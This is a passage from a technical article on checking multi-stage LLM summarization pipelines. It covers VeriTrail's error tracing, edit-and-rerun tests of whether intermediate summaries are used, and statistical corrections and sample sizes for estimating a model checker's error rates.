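Tracing improved both balanced accuracy and macro F1 on the news claims. On the books, it improved balanced accuracy but lowered macro F1, because the hybrid raised more false alarms. Metropolitansky and Larson, who rely mainly on macro F1 here, conclude that the model's choice of evidence explains most of VeriTrail's advantage on books.

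The comparison does not include a method that lets a model choose evidence directly from the source, without tracing. If such a method matched VeriTrail, developers would not need the intermediate outputs to find unsupported claims, but they would still need them to find where the errors began.

### Mistakes in the verdicts

Metropolitansky and Larson read 60 of VeriTrail's wrong verdicts for each dataset. When VeriTrail accepted an unsupported claim, the model had usually drawn an invalid inference or overlooked part of the claim. One claim described a character as eager to reunite with her husband, Harry. The evidence showed that she was eager to see Harry but not that they were married. Another claim stated that NATO and its members had sent weapons to Ukraine. The model accepted this claim even after generating a note that the evidence mentioned only the members.

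Wrong rejections had more varied causes. In one case, the model found the sentence about a decline in Nike's clothing sales but missed the heading "North America" several lines above it, so it could not confirm the region. In another, the claim was that a novel connects three women's stories, and the evidence was spread across the book. The inquiry report could cause both problems, because a finding may depend on a section heading, and a claim that the board repeatedly delayed safety work would need evidence from several chapters.

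The number of sentences in each prompt affects how often this happens. VeriTrail did best with 40 sentences per prompt on the news claims and 160 on the books, possibly because evidence in a novel depends more on the surrounding text. It did worse with 320 on both datasets.

### Where the errors began

An appendix to the VeriTrail paper reports the error stages for claims that VeriTrail correctly flagged. The figures are averages over versions of the program with different models and settings, 13 for the books and 15 for the news questions.

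| Pipeline | Stage | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical merging (books) | Chunk summaries | 20% |
| | Second-level summaries | 47% |
| | Final summary | 32% |
| GraphRAG (news) | Descriptions of entities and relationships | 15% |
| | Combined descriptions | 9% |
| | Community summaries | 41% |
| | Partial answers | 13% |
| | Final answer | 22% |

If these figures are right, merging caused almost four fifths of the errors in the book summaries. The earlier calculation about where to put a gate assumed that more than 60 percent of the errors in the final inquiry summary began in the chunk summaries. If the true share is 20 percent, a gate that catches and repairs three quarters of the errors in the chunk summaries would remove only about 15 percent of those in the final summary. That would strengthen the case for checking the final summary or for showing the chunks to the merging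 calls.

Most of the content in the chunk summaries never reaches the final summary, and VeriTrail cannot count an error in a sentence that a merging call dropped, so the 20 percent does not show that the chunk summaries were accurate. In GraphRAG, the 41 percent for community summaries supports the earlier advice to check reused texts before the program stores them.

The figures for the books come from a small sample of about 30 unsupported claims in six books. The 13 versions traced these same claims repeatedly. The published confidence interval for the second-level summaries, 42 to 53 percent, is probably too narrow because it seems to treat repeated traces of one claim as separate evidence.

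### Nobody verified the named stages

The human labels in both datasets show whether the source supports each final claim, but not which stage introduced the unsupported content. VeriTrail's accuracy figures therefore measure only its verdicts, and no published figure measures how often it identifies the right stage.

Metropolitansky and Larson tested only whether different versions of VeriTrail agree. The versions' distributions of error stages were very similar, differing on average by 0.02 for the books and 0.03 for the news questions on a scale from 0 to 1. But two versions could each attribute half of the errors to merging and each pick a different half. All the versions also use the same rule for naming the stage, so they could all make the same mistakes.

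Wrong verdicts during the search can make VeriTrail place an error too late or too early in the pipeline. Suppose the model misses M2.14 in round 1 of the search for the rejected repair. With q = 1, the search ends at once, and VeriTrail attributes the error to the final call, two stages too late. With q = 3, the search continues to the chunk summaries, finds S7.22 and still identifies the right stage. The many false alarms at q = 1 suggest that such misses are common, so that setting probably places many errors too close to the end. The model may also accept a text that supports only part of the claim, which places the error too close to the source. When an end check has already shown that a claim is wrong, q = 3 is therefore the better setting for locating the error.

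A person can verify the stage VeriTrail identifies by checking that the text it traces the error to supports the claim and that the text's inputs, taken together, do not. For the repair, this means reading S7 and C7. Checking 20 or 30 traced errors this way would give a first estimate of how often the identified stage is right. A developer could also insert errors at known stages to test the tracing.

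### Omissions and gradual changes

A backward search has to start from a claim, so it cannot find the missing dissent any more than an end check can. To trace an omission, the developer has to search forward. The developer starts from C3, which records the dissent, and follows the edges to S3, M1 and F. The first text without the dissent shows where it was lost. In the inquiry pipeline, every chunk has only one path to the final summary, so tracing a missing fact takes at most three lookups.

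The required line on dissents can turn some omissions into claims. If S3 falsely states that nobody dissented and the later summaries repeat this, VeriTrail can trace the false statement in the final summary. Every summary supports the claim but chunk 3 does not, so the chunk summaries are the error stage. This trace takes a lot of computation, however, because all 15 chunk summaries contain evidence, so the search has to cover all 15 chunks.

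When the wording changes gradually across stages, VeriTrail can detect the error, but its choice of stage is nearly arbitrary. Suppose the earlier change from "deferred" in C7 to "did not approve" in S7 and "turned down" in M2 ends with "rejected" in F. VeriTrail can detect this because it compares the final wording with every level and eventually with the chunk itself. If the model classifies "did not approve" as supporting "rejected", VeriTrail attributes the error to S7, although S7 is a fair summary of C7. Otherwise, it attributes the error to M2. A sensible fix is to instruct the model at every level to preserve the exact status of a decision. Metropolitansky and Larson did not test such cases separately, so their results don't show how common they are in real pipelines.

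### Finding the faulty step in an agent's run

Researchers who study agents have measured how often a model names the right step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work together. They look for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, τ is the original run, and τ(t) is the run with step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow from it, the decisive step is:

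t* = the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(t)) = 0

This definition of blame is stricter than VeriTrail's, which identifies where a statement entered the texts, because it requires that correcting the step would have changed the outcome. In practice, three experts chose the steps by studying the logs. They spent about 84 hours on 184 failures, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their first labels.

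Zhang and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the same task in three ways: with the whole log at once, one step at a time, or in halves that it narrowed down by binary search. Reading the whole log was best for naming the responsible agent, with 53.5 percent correct. Going step by step was best for naming the step, but only 14.2 percent of answers were correct, compared with about 12 percent for random guessing. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

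Newer models did better on a newer benchmark, *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which contains 693 agent runs averaging 7.6 steps. Of these, 443 ended in a plausible but wrong answer. When given the whole run at once, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the step that introduced the error in 41.1 percent of the wrong runs, and GPT-5 did so in 32.7 percent. GPT-5 improved to 42.7 percent when it received the run step by step, but this used more than three times as many tokens. Random guessing scored 8.7 percent.

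These scores may be lower than a developer would see in practice, because Liu and colleagues removed runs on which four model judges fully agreed. Even the human annotators initially agreed on the step in only 77.9 percent of cases. The annotators also worked with suggestions from models, which may have favored models that reason similarly. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, so current models may score higher.

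Tool errors were the hardest in AgentHallu, and the five commercial models averaged 11.6 percent on them. These errors include runs where an agent failed to call a tool it needed. A missing call, like the lost dissent, leaves no wrong statement for a checker to find.

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues) divides 2,790 runs by research agents into short spans to locate errors within them. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues) classifies errors in the intermediate steps of industrial agent systems. *TRAIL* reports that long-context models struggle to debug human-annotated agent logs.

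None of these results measures VeriTrail's accuracy. Its task should be easier in some respects, because the graph records which texts each call received and the claim gives the model something specific to look for, while agent logs often provide neither. But the results do show that a model can give a confident account of where a run went wrong and still usually name the wrong step.

Counts over many failures may be more reliable than individual traces. In one system that Zhang and colleagues examined, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, although they rarely found the exact step. A developer of the inquiry pipeline could trace 30 wrong claims from several reports and start with the stage that VeriTrail identifies most often. This fails if the wrong traces mostly point to the same stage, which is a real risk with q = 1.

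## Testing whether an intermediate output determines the result

A trace can show that S7 supports a claim in the final summary, but not that the model took the claim from S7. Suppose S7 and the final summary both correctly state that the board deferred the repair. The sentence in S7 explains the one in the final summary only if the later calls used it. The claim could instead have come from a source passage, if the pipeline gave them one, or from the model's training data.

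A model summarizing a famous book may draw on what it learned in training, as the title-only summaries of novels showed. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compares summaries that models wrote from a book's full text with summaries they wrote from memory. The full text gave better results for most books, but the summaries from memory scored higher for some.

An intermediate output is readable if a person can follow it, and used if changing its content changes what later stages produce. A developer can establish that an output is used with an edit-and-rerun test, but not by reading it. The developer changes something in the stored output, runs the later stages again and looks for the change in the final output.

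### Mistakes inserted into a model's reasoning

Researchers have used such tests to study whether a model's written reasoning explains its answers. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) ran one in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, as part of the experiment on subquestions mentioned earlier. An early Claude model first reasoned about 1,200 multiple-choice questions in three ways. The researchers then had it insert a mistake into one step, rewrite the reasoning that followed and answer again.

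| Way of reasoning | Answers changed by a mistake |
|---|---|
| Step by step in one response | 9.6% |
| Subquestions in one response | 28.7% |
| Subquestions in separate calls | 33.6% |

The answers depended most on the written steps when the model worked in separate calls, which is encouraging for staged pipelines. But nobody knows how many answers should have changed. A mistake in a minor step may not affect the answer, and two of the four question sets offered only two choices. The rates of changed answers also include any that random sampling would have changed without a mistake.

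### Tasks with one right response to each edit

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure into a decision, so each edit to the structure has one correct decision. In a chemistry grading task, the model marks six to eight rubric items true or false, and the grade is the number of true items. In the other tasks, the model answers yes-or-no questions to check a claim, writes a query to check a statement against a table, or traces a program's variables to predict its output.

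If the model's structure was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one. If it was right, they changed it so that it implied a different decision. They then gave the model the original question again, with the edited structure as the start of its reply, so it only had to add the decision. In one example, the model had marked seven items true and given a grade of 7. After the researchers changed one item to false, it gave a 6.

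The table averages the published results for 12 open models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters.

| Task | Decision matches the model's own structure | Decision matches the edited structure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Fact-checking | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Statements about tables | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Program tracing | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues emphasize the gap between the first and last columns, which is 17 to 24 points on three tasks. They conclude that the structures influence decisions without reliably determining them. But the gap overstates the effect of editing, because a decision must match twice to count in the last column. Judging by the first two columns alone, consistency fell by 5 to 16 points on those three tasks and rose by 19 points on the statements about tables.

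The clearest signs that models bypass the intermediate structure come from program tracing. Suppose a program adds 1 to an input of 3 and doubles the result. The correct trace contains y = 4, and the output is 8. If an edit changes the trace to y = 7, the output should be 14, but the model can still read the program and calculate 8. The largest model's output matched its own traces in 74 percent of cases and the edited traces in only 17 percent. The fact-checking models didn't need their checklists either, since their verdicts were right 82 percent of the time on average without a checklist and about 60 percent with one.

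Models also followed edits that introduced errors more often than edits that corrected them. This is a concern for gates, because a correction helps only if the next stage uses it. But the corrected cases were ones the model had initially got wrong, so they may have been harder.

The researchers tried three remedies:

- **An external tool:** The model copied its structure into a call to a program, which applied the rule. This reduced the gap to less than 3 points in most of the comparisons, which covered eight models. The paper's text and main table give different original gaps for fact-checking, so the size of the improvement there is uncertain.
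- **Stronger prompts:** The prompt warned that someone might have edited the structure and told the model to give it priority. In chemistry grading, the share of decisions that matched both times rose from 52 to 63 percent for Qwen-3 8B but fell from 27 to 17 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Some larger models improved considerably in fact-checking, and Qwen-3 32B rose from 50 to 76 percent.
- **Preference training:** The researchers trained two 8B models to prefer responses that followed an edit over responses that ignored it. Qwen-3 8B rose from 52 to 73 percent in chemistry grading. In fact-checking, its accuracy rose from 63 to 92 percent, but the share that matched both times went from 31 to 29 percent.

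The tool makes the decision depend on the structure, but the structure can still be wrong. With the tool, average accuracy fell on three of the four tasks, including a drop from 49 to 28 percent on the statements about tables. Still, if a fixed rule connects two stages, ordinary code is the most dependable way to apply it.

These results may not carry over to current pipelines. They come from open models with reasoning turned off, and the models wrote the structure and the decision in one reply rather than in separate calls.

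### Agents that make little use of their summaries

*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested texts closer to summaries. The agents in the study stored raw records of earlier attempts, condensed lessons drawn from those attempts, or both. Damaging the raw records usually lowered an agent's success rate, but damaging the lessons usually made little difference. The pattern was the same in tests with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro.

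One of the systems stores only condensed lessons. Removing them lowered its success on web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant advice or meaningless characters had little effect. Testing only removal would have suggested that the agent used the lessons' content. To test whether S7 determines what the final summary says about the repair, the developer therefore has to change S7's content instead of deleting S7.

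Condensed lessons are often vague, and an agent on a website can look at the page instead of relying on them. A merging call that receives only summaries will probably depend on them more, because it has no other input. In question answering, Zhao and colleagues found that damaging even the raw records often had little effect, probably because the models already knew enough to answer.

Other researchers have used similar edits on chains of steps. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes replacing one reasoning step with a contradictory one and rerunning the agent from there. *Counterfactual-based Agent Influence Ranker for Agentic AI Workflows* (2025) uses a model to rewrite an agent's output as a different but plausible one.

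### Editing one fact in a chunk summary

Summarization has no fixed rule that determines the whole output, but the right response to a single edited fact is still clear. If the final summary mentions the fact, it should give the new value. For the inquiry report, the test could work like this:

1. The developer picks a fact that appears in the final summary and in only one chunk summary. For example, S12 states that the inquiry recommends inspections every six months.
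2. The developer changes "six" to "nine" wherever S12 gives the interval.
3. The program reruns M3 and F. The other chunk summaries, M1 and M2 stay as they were.
4. The program also reruns M3 and F from the unedited S12.
5. A checker who doesn't know which run is which records whether each final summary has the new value, the original value or neither.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) gives useful rules for such edits, although it applies them to the source. The edit must change the fact, not just its wording. It should keep the same type of value and grammatical form, and the result must be plausible. For example, the paper changes "nearly three quarters" of schools to "nearly two thirds". The method also uses paraphrases as a control. In the inquiry pipeline, rewording the sentence about inspections should leave "six months" in the final summary. If it doesn't, the later calls may be reacting to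 any change in the text.

Keeping the other texts fixed ensures that they cannot cause a difference. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) takes the same precaution when it deletes one search result from an agent's run and replays the run from that point.

The unedited reruns measure random variation. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) explains that hosted models can give different outputs for the same prompt even with the randomness setting at zero, because of rounding and how servers group requests. Some edits also resemble changes that a model makes anyway. For example, a merging call might change "recommended" to "required" even if the developer hadn't.

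The fact should appear in only one chunk summary because duplicates can hide an effect. If S6 and S7 both give the date of the repair, the model can take it from either one, so editing them one at a time might change nothing and make both look unused. Editing both together avoids this. Shah addresses the related problem of failures that require two bad steps by averaging each step's effect over combinations of the other steps. In a simulation where two steps together had a total effect of 0.91, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45.

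### A worked example with 50 edits

Suppose the developer tests 50 facts from several reports, one at a time, in a re-grounded pipeline whose second-level calls receive both the chunk summaries and the chunks. Each rerun takes two calls, so 50 edited and 50 unedited reruns take 200 calls. These results are invented:

| Value in the final summary | Edited runs | Unedited reruns |
|---|---|---|
| New value | 31 | 2 |
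| Original value | 8 | 40 |
| Neither | 11 | 8 |

The new value appears in 62 percent of the edited runs and 4 percent of the unedited ones, a difference of 58 points:

31/50 − 2/50 = 0.62 − 0.04 = 0.58

Random variation is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The 95 percent confidence intervals are about 48 to 74 percent for the edited runs and 1 to 13 percent for the unedited ones. If many of the facts came from the same report, the real uncertainty would be greater.

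The chunk summaries therefore determined most of the tested facts, so checking the summaries for errors is worthwhile. The result applies only to facts that reach the final summary, because the developer tested only those facts.

In 31 runs, a false value reached the final summary even though the second-level call had received the chunk with the correct one. This is a weakness in the pipeline, because the developer should want false edits to disappear when later stages can see the source. If later stages receive only summaries, the edited value should appear whenever the final summary mentions the fact.

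### When an edit does not appear

The new value is missing from the final summary in 19 of the edited runs. In 11 of these, the summary does not mention the fact. The summary also omits the fact in 8 of the unedited reruns, so most of the 11 omissions are probably unrelated to the edits.

The 8 runs that kept the original value are ambiguous. The second-level call may not have used the chunk summary, in which case checking that summary reveals little about the final text. Or it may have detected the conflict and corrected the value from the chunk, which would mean the re-grounding worked.

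*Breaking the Chain* has the same ambiguity, because the model could still see the original question. A model that answers 8 after the edit to y = 7 has failed to follow the trace but has given the program's correct output. The ambiguity does not affect cases where the researchers corrected a wrong structure, because the corrected structure agrees with the question.

To separate the two explanations, the developer removes only the source passage that gives the original value and repeats the edited run. An unedited run without the passage shows whether the removal alone changes the result.

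| With the passage | Without the passage | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Original value | New value | The source overrode the summary |
| Original value | Original value | The call ignored the edited text |
| New value | New value | The summary determined the fact |

Suppose 6 of the 8 runs now give the new value and 2 still give the original. In the 6 runs, the source probably overrode the edit. In the other 2, the original value must have come from somewhere else, such as the model's training data, a lucky guess or a duplicate the developer overlooked. To test for prior knowledge or guessing, the developer can give the model only the report's title and ask for the fact, much as Hicke and colleagues did with whole novels. Six months is a common interval for inspections, so an unusual number would make a better test.

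The extra run cannot show whether the call compared the summary with the chunk or just used the chunk. The developer could test whether the call can detect conflicts by prompting it to report them and counting how many of the inserted conflicts it reports.

Before building a gate, the developer can test a repair the same way, by changing "rejected" to "deferred" in S7 and rerunning M2 and F several times. If "rejected" still appears in the final summary, a gate that corrects only S7 will not fix the summary.

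## Measuring the checker's errors and choosing how many outputs to inspect

Gates, traces and edit tests all depend on correct verdicts about texts. If a model gives the verdicts, the developer needs to know how often it is wrong. Sensitivity is the share of unsupported claims that the checker flags, and specificity is the share of supported claims that it passes. To measure either one, the developer needs claims whose correct verdicts are known, because people have judged them or because the developer inserted the errors.

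### A labeled sample for each stage

To build a human-labeled sample, the developer draws claims at random from one stage's outputs and has people judge them against the source without seeing the checker's verdicts. The sample has to include claims that the checker passed, because the errors it missed are among them. Finding these errors takes a lot of reading. Only 2.5 percent of the book claims that VeriTrail passed with q = 1 were unsupported, so someone who read 200 of them would find about five errors.

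Each stage needs its own sample because the checking task differs between stages. A claim in S7 has to be compared with 8,000 tokens of source text, and a claim in M2 with 40,000. M2 is also more likely to combine facts from several passages. VeriTrail's published rates are for final claims and may not apply to intermediate outputs.

The people who label the sample make mistakes too. Metropolitansky and Larson chose their four annotators by testing six candidates on 42 claims, and gave them feedback after the first batch. The annotators had to quote evidence when they judged a claim supported or refuted. They could also mark any verdict as uncertain, and at least one annotator did so for 44 percent of the claims. Some disagreements were plain errors. At least two people should therefore label part of each stage's sample, and the developer should measure their agreement before the labelers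 discuss their differences.

Even rare labeling mistakes distort the results. Suppose 13.6 percent of claims are unsupported and the annotators wrongly reject 3 percent of the supported ones. A perfect checker would then seem to catch only 84 percent of the errors, because the wrongly rejected claims would count as errors it missed.

Sensitivity is also hard to measure precisely. A random sample of 200 claims with the same error rate contains only about 27 unsupported ones. If the checker flags 23 of them, its measured sensitivity is 85 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 68 to 94 percent.

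### Errors inserted at known places

When errors are rarer, human labeling becomes very slow. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts compared 1,161 peer reviews with the papers under review and found 20 errors. At that rate, finding 100 errors would require reading about 5,800 reviews. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) gives this kind of effort as a reason to insert errors instead, since the developer then knows where each one is.

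For the inquiry pipeline, a program could change a decision's status, a figure or the order of two events in some chunk summaries, and delete a dissent from others. *FRED* (2025) describes useful precautions for financial texts, such as using several models to write the errors, drawing the error types at random from a fixed list and inserting more errors in longer passages. The developer should also confirm that each edited claim is unsupported, and mix in unedited summaries to measure false alarms.

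Inserted errors can be easier to find than natural ones. If a program changes "deferred" to "rejected" in one sentence of S7, the next sentence may still refer to a deferral until the next budget. A model that misread the chunk would probably have made both sentences consistent. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) reports an extreme case with detectors that compare the meaning of an answer with its source. The detectors raised no false alarms when the errors were answers swapped in from other questions, but they flagged every correct answer when the errors were written by ChatGPT, because most of those errors were subtle rewordings or plausible inferences.

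Errors inserted to test a checker can be harder to find than natural ones. An inserted error may change a single digit and leave the rest of the sentence intact, whereas a weak model may invent a whole event, which is easier to notice. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) cites an argument by Guerreiro and others that artificial translation errors differ fundamentally from real ones. *Mycelium* (2026) warns that results on inserted errors may not carry over to natural ones.

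*Mycelium* also describes a compromise, in which the model makes its own mistakes under conditions that encourage them. For example, the developer could remove half of chunk 7 from the prompt, ask for a summary of the usual length and check the result against what the model received. But any artificial test is probably most useful for ruling checkers out. A checker that misses most of the inserted changes from "deferred" to "rejected" is unsuitable for this pipeline, while one that finds them all still needs testing on natural errors.

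### Checkers that miss the same errors

A model that checks its own summary may misread a passage the same way both times. It may also add a false fact it learned in training to the summary and then accept that fact when checking. According to *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a model can make errors based on false knowledge confidently and consistently across repeated answers, so the most direct way to find them is to compare the answers with outside evidence. Cai and colleagues note that groups of agents can also share an error when their judgments are correlated.

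In a review of known biases, Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (*LLM-FACETS*, 2026) note that a judge's preference for text like its own can extend to its whole model family. A checker from another provider is a sensible precaution, but it may have learned from much of the same text as the model it checks.

A developer can use labeled errors to measure how often two checkers miss the same ones. Suppose each checker misses 20 of 100 unsupported claims. If their misses were independent, about 4 claims would get past both checkers, and together they would catch about 96. If 15 claims get past both, they catch 85 together, so the second checker adds only 5 to the 80 that the first one caught. The test should use natural errors where possible, because two checkers may both catch inserted errors easily and still miss the same natural ones.

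### Correcting the flag rate

The share of claims that a checker flags is usually different from the share that are unsupported, because some flags are false alarms and some errors go unflagged:

flag rate = sensitivity × true error rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true error rate)

Solving for the true error rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

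true error rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

On the book claims, VeriTrail with q = 1 had a sensitivity of 86.5 percent and a specificity of 82.8 percent. Its published results imply a flag rate of about 26.6 percent:

(0.266 + 0.828 − 1) / (0.865 + 0.828 − 1) = 0.094 / 0.693 ≈ 0.136

So about 13.6 percent of the claims were unsupported, roughly half the flag rate. This result necessarily agrees with the human labels, because the checker's sensitivity and specificity were calculated from the same claims. The correction becomes useful when the developer applies that sensitivity and specificity to new, unlabeled claims.

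Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction to language model judges and add a confidence interval. (They treat a correct response as the positive case, so their sensitivity is the specificity here.) Leaving out small adjustments, the standard error is:

SE = √[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + r² × a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a + b − 1)

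Here f is the flag rate among n automatically checked claims, r is the corrected error rate, and a and b are the checker's sensitivity and specificity. The numbers of supported and unsupported claims that people have labeled are m₀ and m₁. With VeriTrail's rates, 100 labels of each kind and a very large n, the estimate of 13.6 percent has a margin of about 9.3 points either way. Checking more claims automatically cannot reduce this margin, because the uncertainty comes from the labels. Lee and colleagues' rule would divide the same 200 labels into about 150 supported and 50 unsupported claims, which reduces the margin to about 7.7 points.

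*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the correction assumes a checker better than chance, meaning that its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. The closer the sum is to 1, the more the division magnifies small mistakes. The formula can also give impossible answers. With VeriTrail's rates, a flag rate of 15 percent gives an error rate of about −3 percent. Sampling variation or a specificity measured on a different kind of text could cause this.

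If the checker flags nothing, its flag rate can't be corrected to estimate the true rate. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged nothing in a batch of conversations with transaction agents, and the paper concludes that only independent human labels could bound the true rate. The paper also warns against mixing units. If flags are counted per claim, sensitivity must also be measured per claim, not per summary.

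### When the checker's rates differ between stages

The estimated error rate depends heavily on the checker's specificity. On the news claims, VeriTrail's sensitivity was 89.8 percent and its specificity was 76.2 percent. With those rates, the same 26.6 percent flag rate implies a true error rate of 4.2 percent instead of 13.6 percent.

Within one pipeline, a checker that raises false alarms more often at one stage can make that stage look worse than it is. Suppose 10 percent of the claims are unsupported in both the chunk summaries and the second-level summaries. The checker catches 85 percent of the unsupported claims at both stages but raises false alarms more often on the second-level summaries. It will then flag a larger share of the second-level claims, even though both stages have the same error rate.

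| | Chunk summaries | Second-level summaries |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Specificity | 90% | 80% |
| Flag rate | 17.5% | 26.5% |
| Estimate using each stage's own rates | 10% | 10% |
| Estimate using the chunk summaries' rates for both | 10% | 22% |

A developer who tested the checker only on chunk summaries would conclude that merging more than doubles the error rate, and might rewrite a merging prompt that had added no errors.

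Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an example of this problem when comparing models. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge was much worse at evaluating Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The uncorrected scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both scores with the same sensitivity and specificity widened the gap to 33 points, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. Fiedler did not test pipeline stages, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

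Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 for each model, and the difference between models. A developer can do the same for pipeline stages. A difference clearly above or below zero means the stages should not share a correction. A difference near zero is weaker evidence that they can, because in Fiedler's mathematics test the shared correction still produced a false gap between two almost equally accurate models.

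### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

A developer could also use the labels needed for the correction to estimate the error rate directly, without a checker. Lee and colleagues compared the precision of the two approaches for the same number of labels. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than the direct one, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

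Prediction-powered inference uses the labels in both ways. It starts with the error rate in a small human-labeled sample and adjusts it using the checker's verdicts on a much larger set. A version called PPI++ calculates:

estimate = error rate in the labeled sample + λ × (flag rate among all claims − flag rate in the labeled sample)

Suppose people judge 200 randomly chosen claims and find 15 percent unsupported. The checker flags 30 percent of these claims but only 26.6 percent of all 10,000, so the sample probably has a slightly higher share of unsupported claims than the full set. The weight λ depends on how closely the checker's verdicts match the human labels. With VeriTrail's rates, λ is about 0.42, and the estimate is 15 + 0.42 × (26.6 − 30), or about 13.6 percent. If the checker's verdicts were unrelated to the labels, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would stay near 15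 percent.

The table shows approximate 95 percent margins of error, assuming 200 randomly chosen labels, a true error rate of 13.6 percent, VeriTrail's rates on the book claims, and a very large number of automatic verdicts.

| Method | Margin with q = 1 | Margin with q = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correction formula | 7.5 points | 5.0 points |
| Human labels alone | 4.8 points | 4.8 points |
| PPI++ | 4.0 points | 3.4 points |

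A developer using only human labels would need about 380 of them to match PPI++ with q = 3. The correction does worst here, but the developer can reuse its rates on later runs as long as the checker performs the same way on them. PPI++ needs labels from the set being measured, and Lee and colleagues show that the basic form of prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the error rate in the labeled set differs from the rate in the rest. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more precise than the correction. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at about 15 points, which was too high.

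Newer methods relax some of the requirements. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) trains a classifier to predict where a model judge will agree with people, so that the estimate can leave out the judge's other labels. Its judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with people on 68 percent of about 55,000 comparisons. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most such methods assume a sampling plan that does not depend on earlier results, and offers a model-ranking method without that assumption. A developer who decides which summaries to label next after seeing the first results needs such a method.

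### How many outputs to inspect

Sometimes the developer only wants to know whether a serious fault ever occurs. If a fault affects a share p of independent outputs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n outputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula used earlier for false alarms. For a fault in 2 percent of outputs, this chance reaches 95 percent at 149 outputs. If the checker misses some faults, p must be multiplied by the checker's sensitivity, which is 86.5 percent in the last column.

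| Share of outputs with the fault | Outputs needed, perfect checker | Outputs needed, sensitivity 86.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 34 |
| 5% | 59 | 68 |
| 2% | 149 | 172 |
| 1% | 299 | 345 |

Inspecting 149 outputs without finding a particular fault suggests that it affects fewer than 2 percent of outputs, but doesn't show that it never happens. The inquiry run has only 18 intermediate outputs, so even reading all of them reveals little about rare faults in the pipeline.

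Ten reports of the same size would provide 150 chunk summaries, but these would not be independent. If one report uses "the board" for two different bodies, the model may confuse them in several chunks. Claims within one summary are even more closely related, since a single misreading can produce a wrong decision, a wrong reason and a wrong date. A common approximation for the effective sample size is:

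effective number of claims = number of claims / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here k is the number of claims per summary and ρ measures how similar verdicts within a summary are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 600 claims from 30 summaries and a ρ of 0.1, the effective number of claims is 600 / 2.9, or about 207. Checking the same total number of claims gives more information if they are spread across more summaries, with fewer from each.

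The interval should also account for this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar and corrected the results with the formula above. To calculate intervals, the researchers drew 82 whole papers at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated the result. They did this 10,000 times. Each time, they also varied the judge's sensitivity and specificity to reflect the uncertainty from having only 164 labeled pairs. For the inquiry pipeline, the same procedure would draw whole reports.

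### Dividing the sample among stages

Forty reports like the inquiry's would produce 600 chunk summaries, 120 second-level summaries and 40 final summaries. A random sample of 150 from all 760 would contain about 118, 24 and 8 of these, respectively, and 8 final summaries are too few to learn much about that stage. To compare stages, the developer could inspect all 40 final summaries and 55 from each of the other two stages.

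Some outputs are worth sampling more heavily than their share of the total. The reasons for an early gate, such as reused outputs and omissions that no later stage can repair, are also reasons to oversample an early stage. Within a stage, summaries of chunks with recommendations or dissents matter more than summaries of background chapters. If most errors in the traces seem to begin in the second-level summaries, the developer can check all of them, because there are only three per run.

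Oversampling requires weighting the results. Suppose 120 of the 600 chunk summaries cover recommendations or dissents. The developer inspects 40 of these and finds faults in 8, then inspects 40 of the other 480 and finds faults in 2. The combined sample suggests a fault rate of 10/80, or 12.5 percent, but the estimate for all 600 is lower:

(120 × 0.20 + 480 × 0.05) / 600 = 0.08

### What an evaluation report should disclose

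An evaluation report should give the share of outputs inspected, how the developer chose them, the reference text and checker used, the error rates at each stage with intervals, and any unresolved flags. Fiedler adds that it should state whether the rates are raw or corrected and what uncertainty the intervals cover.

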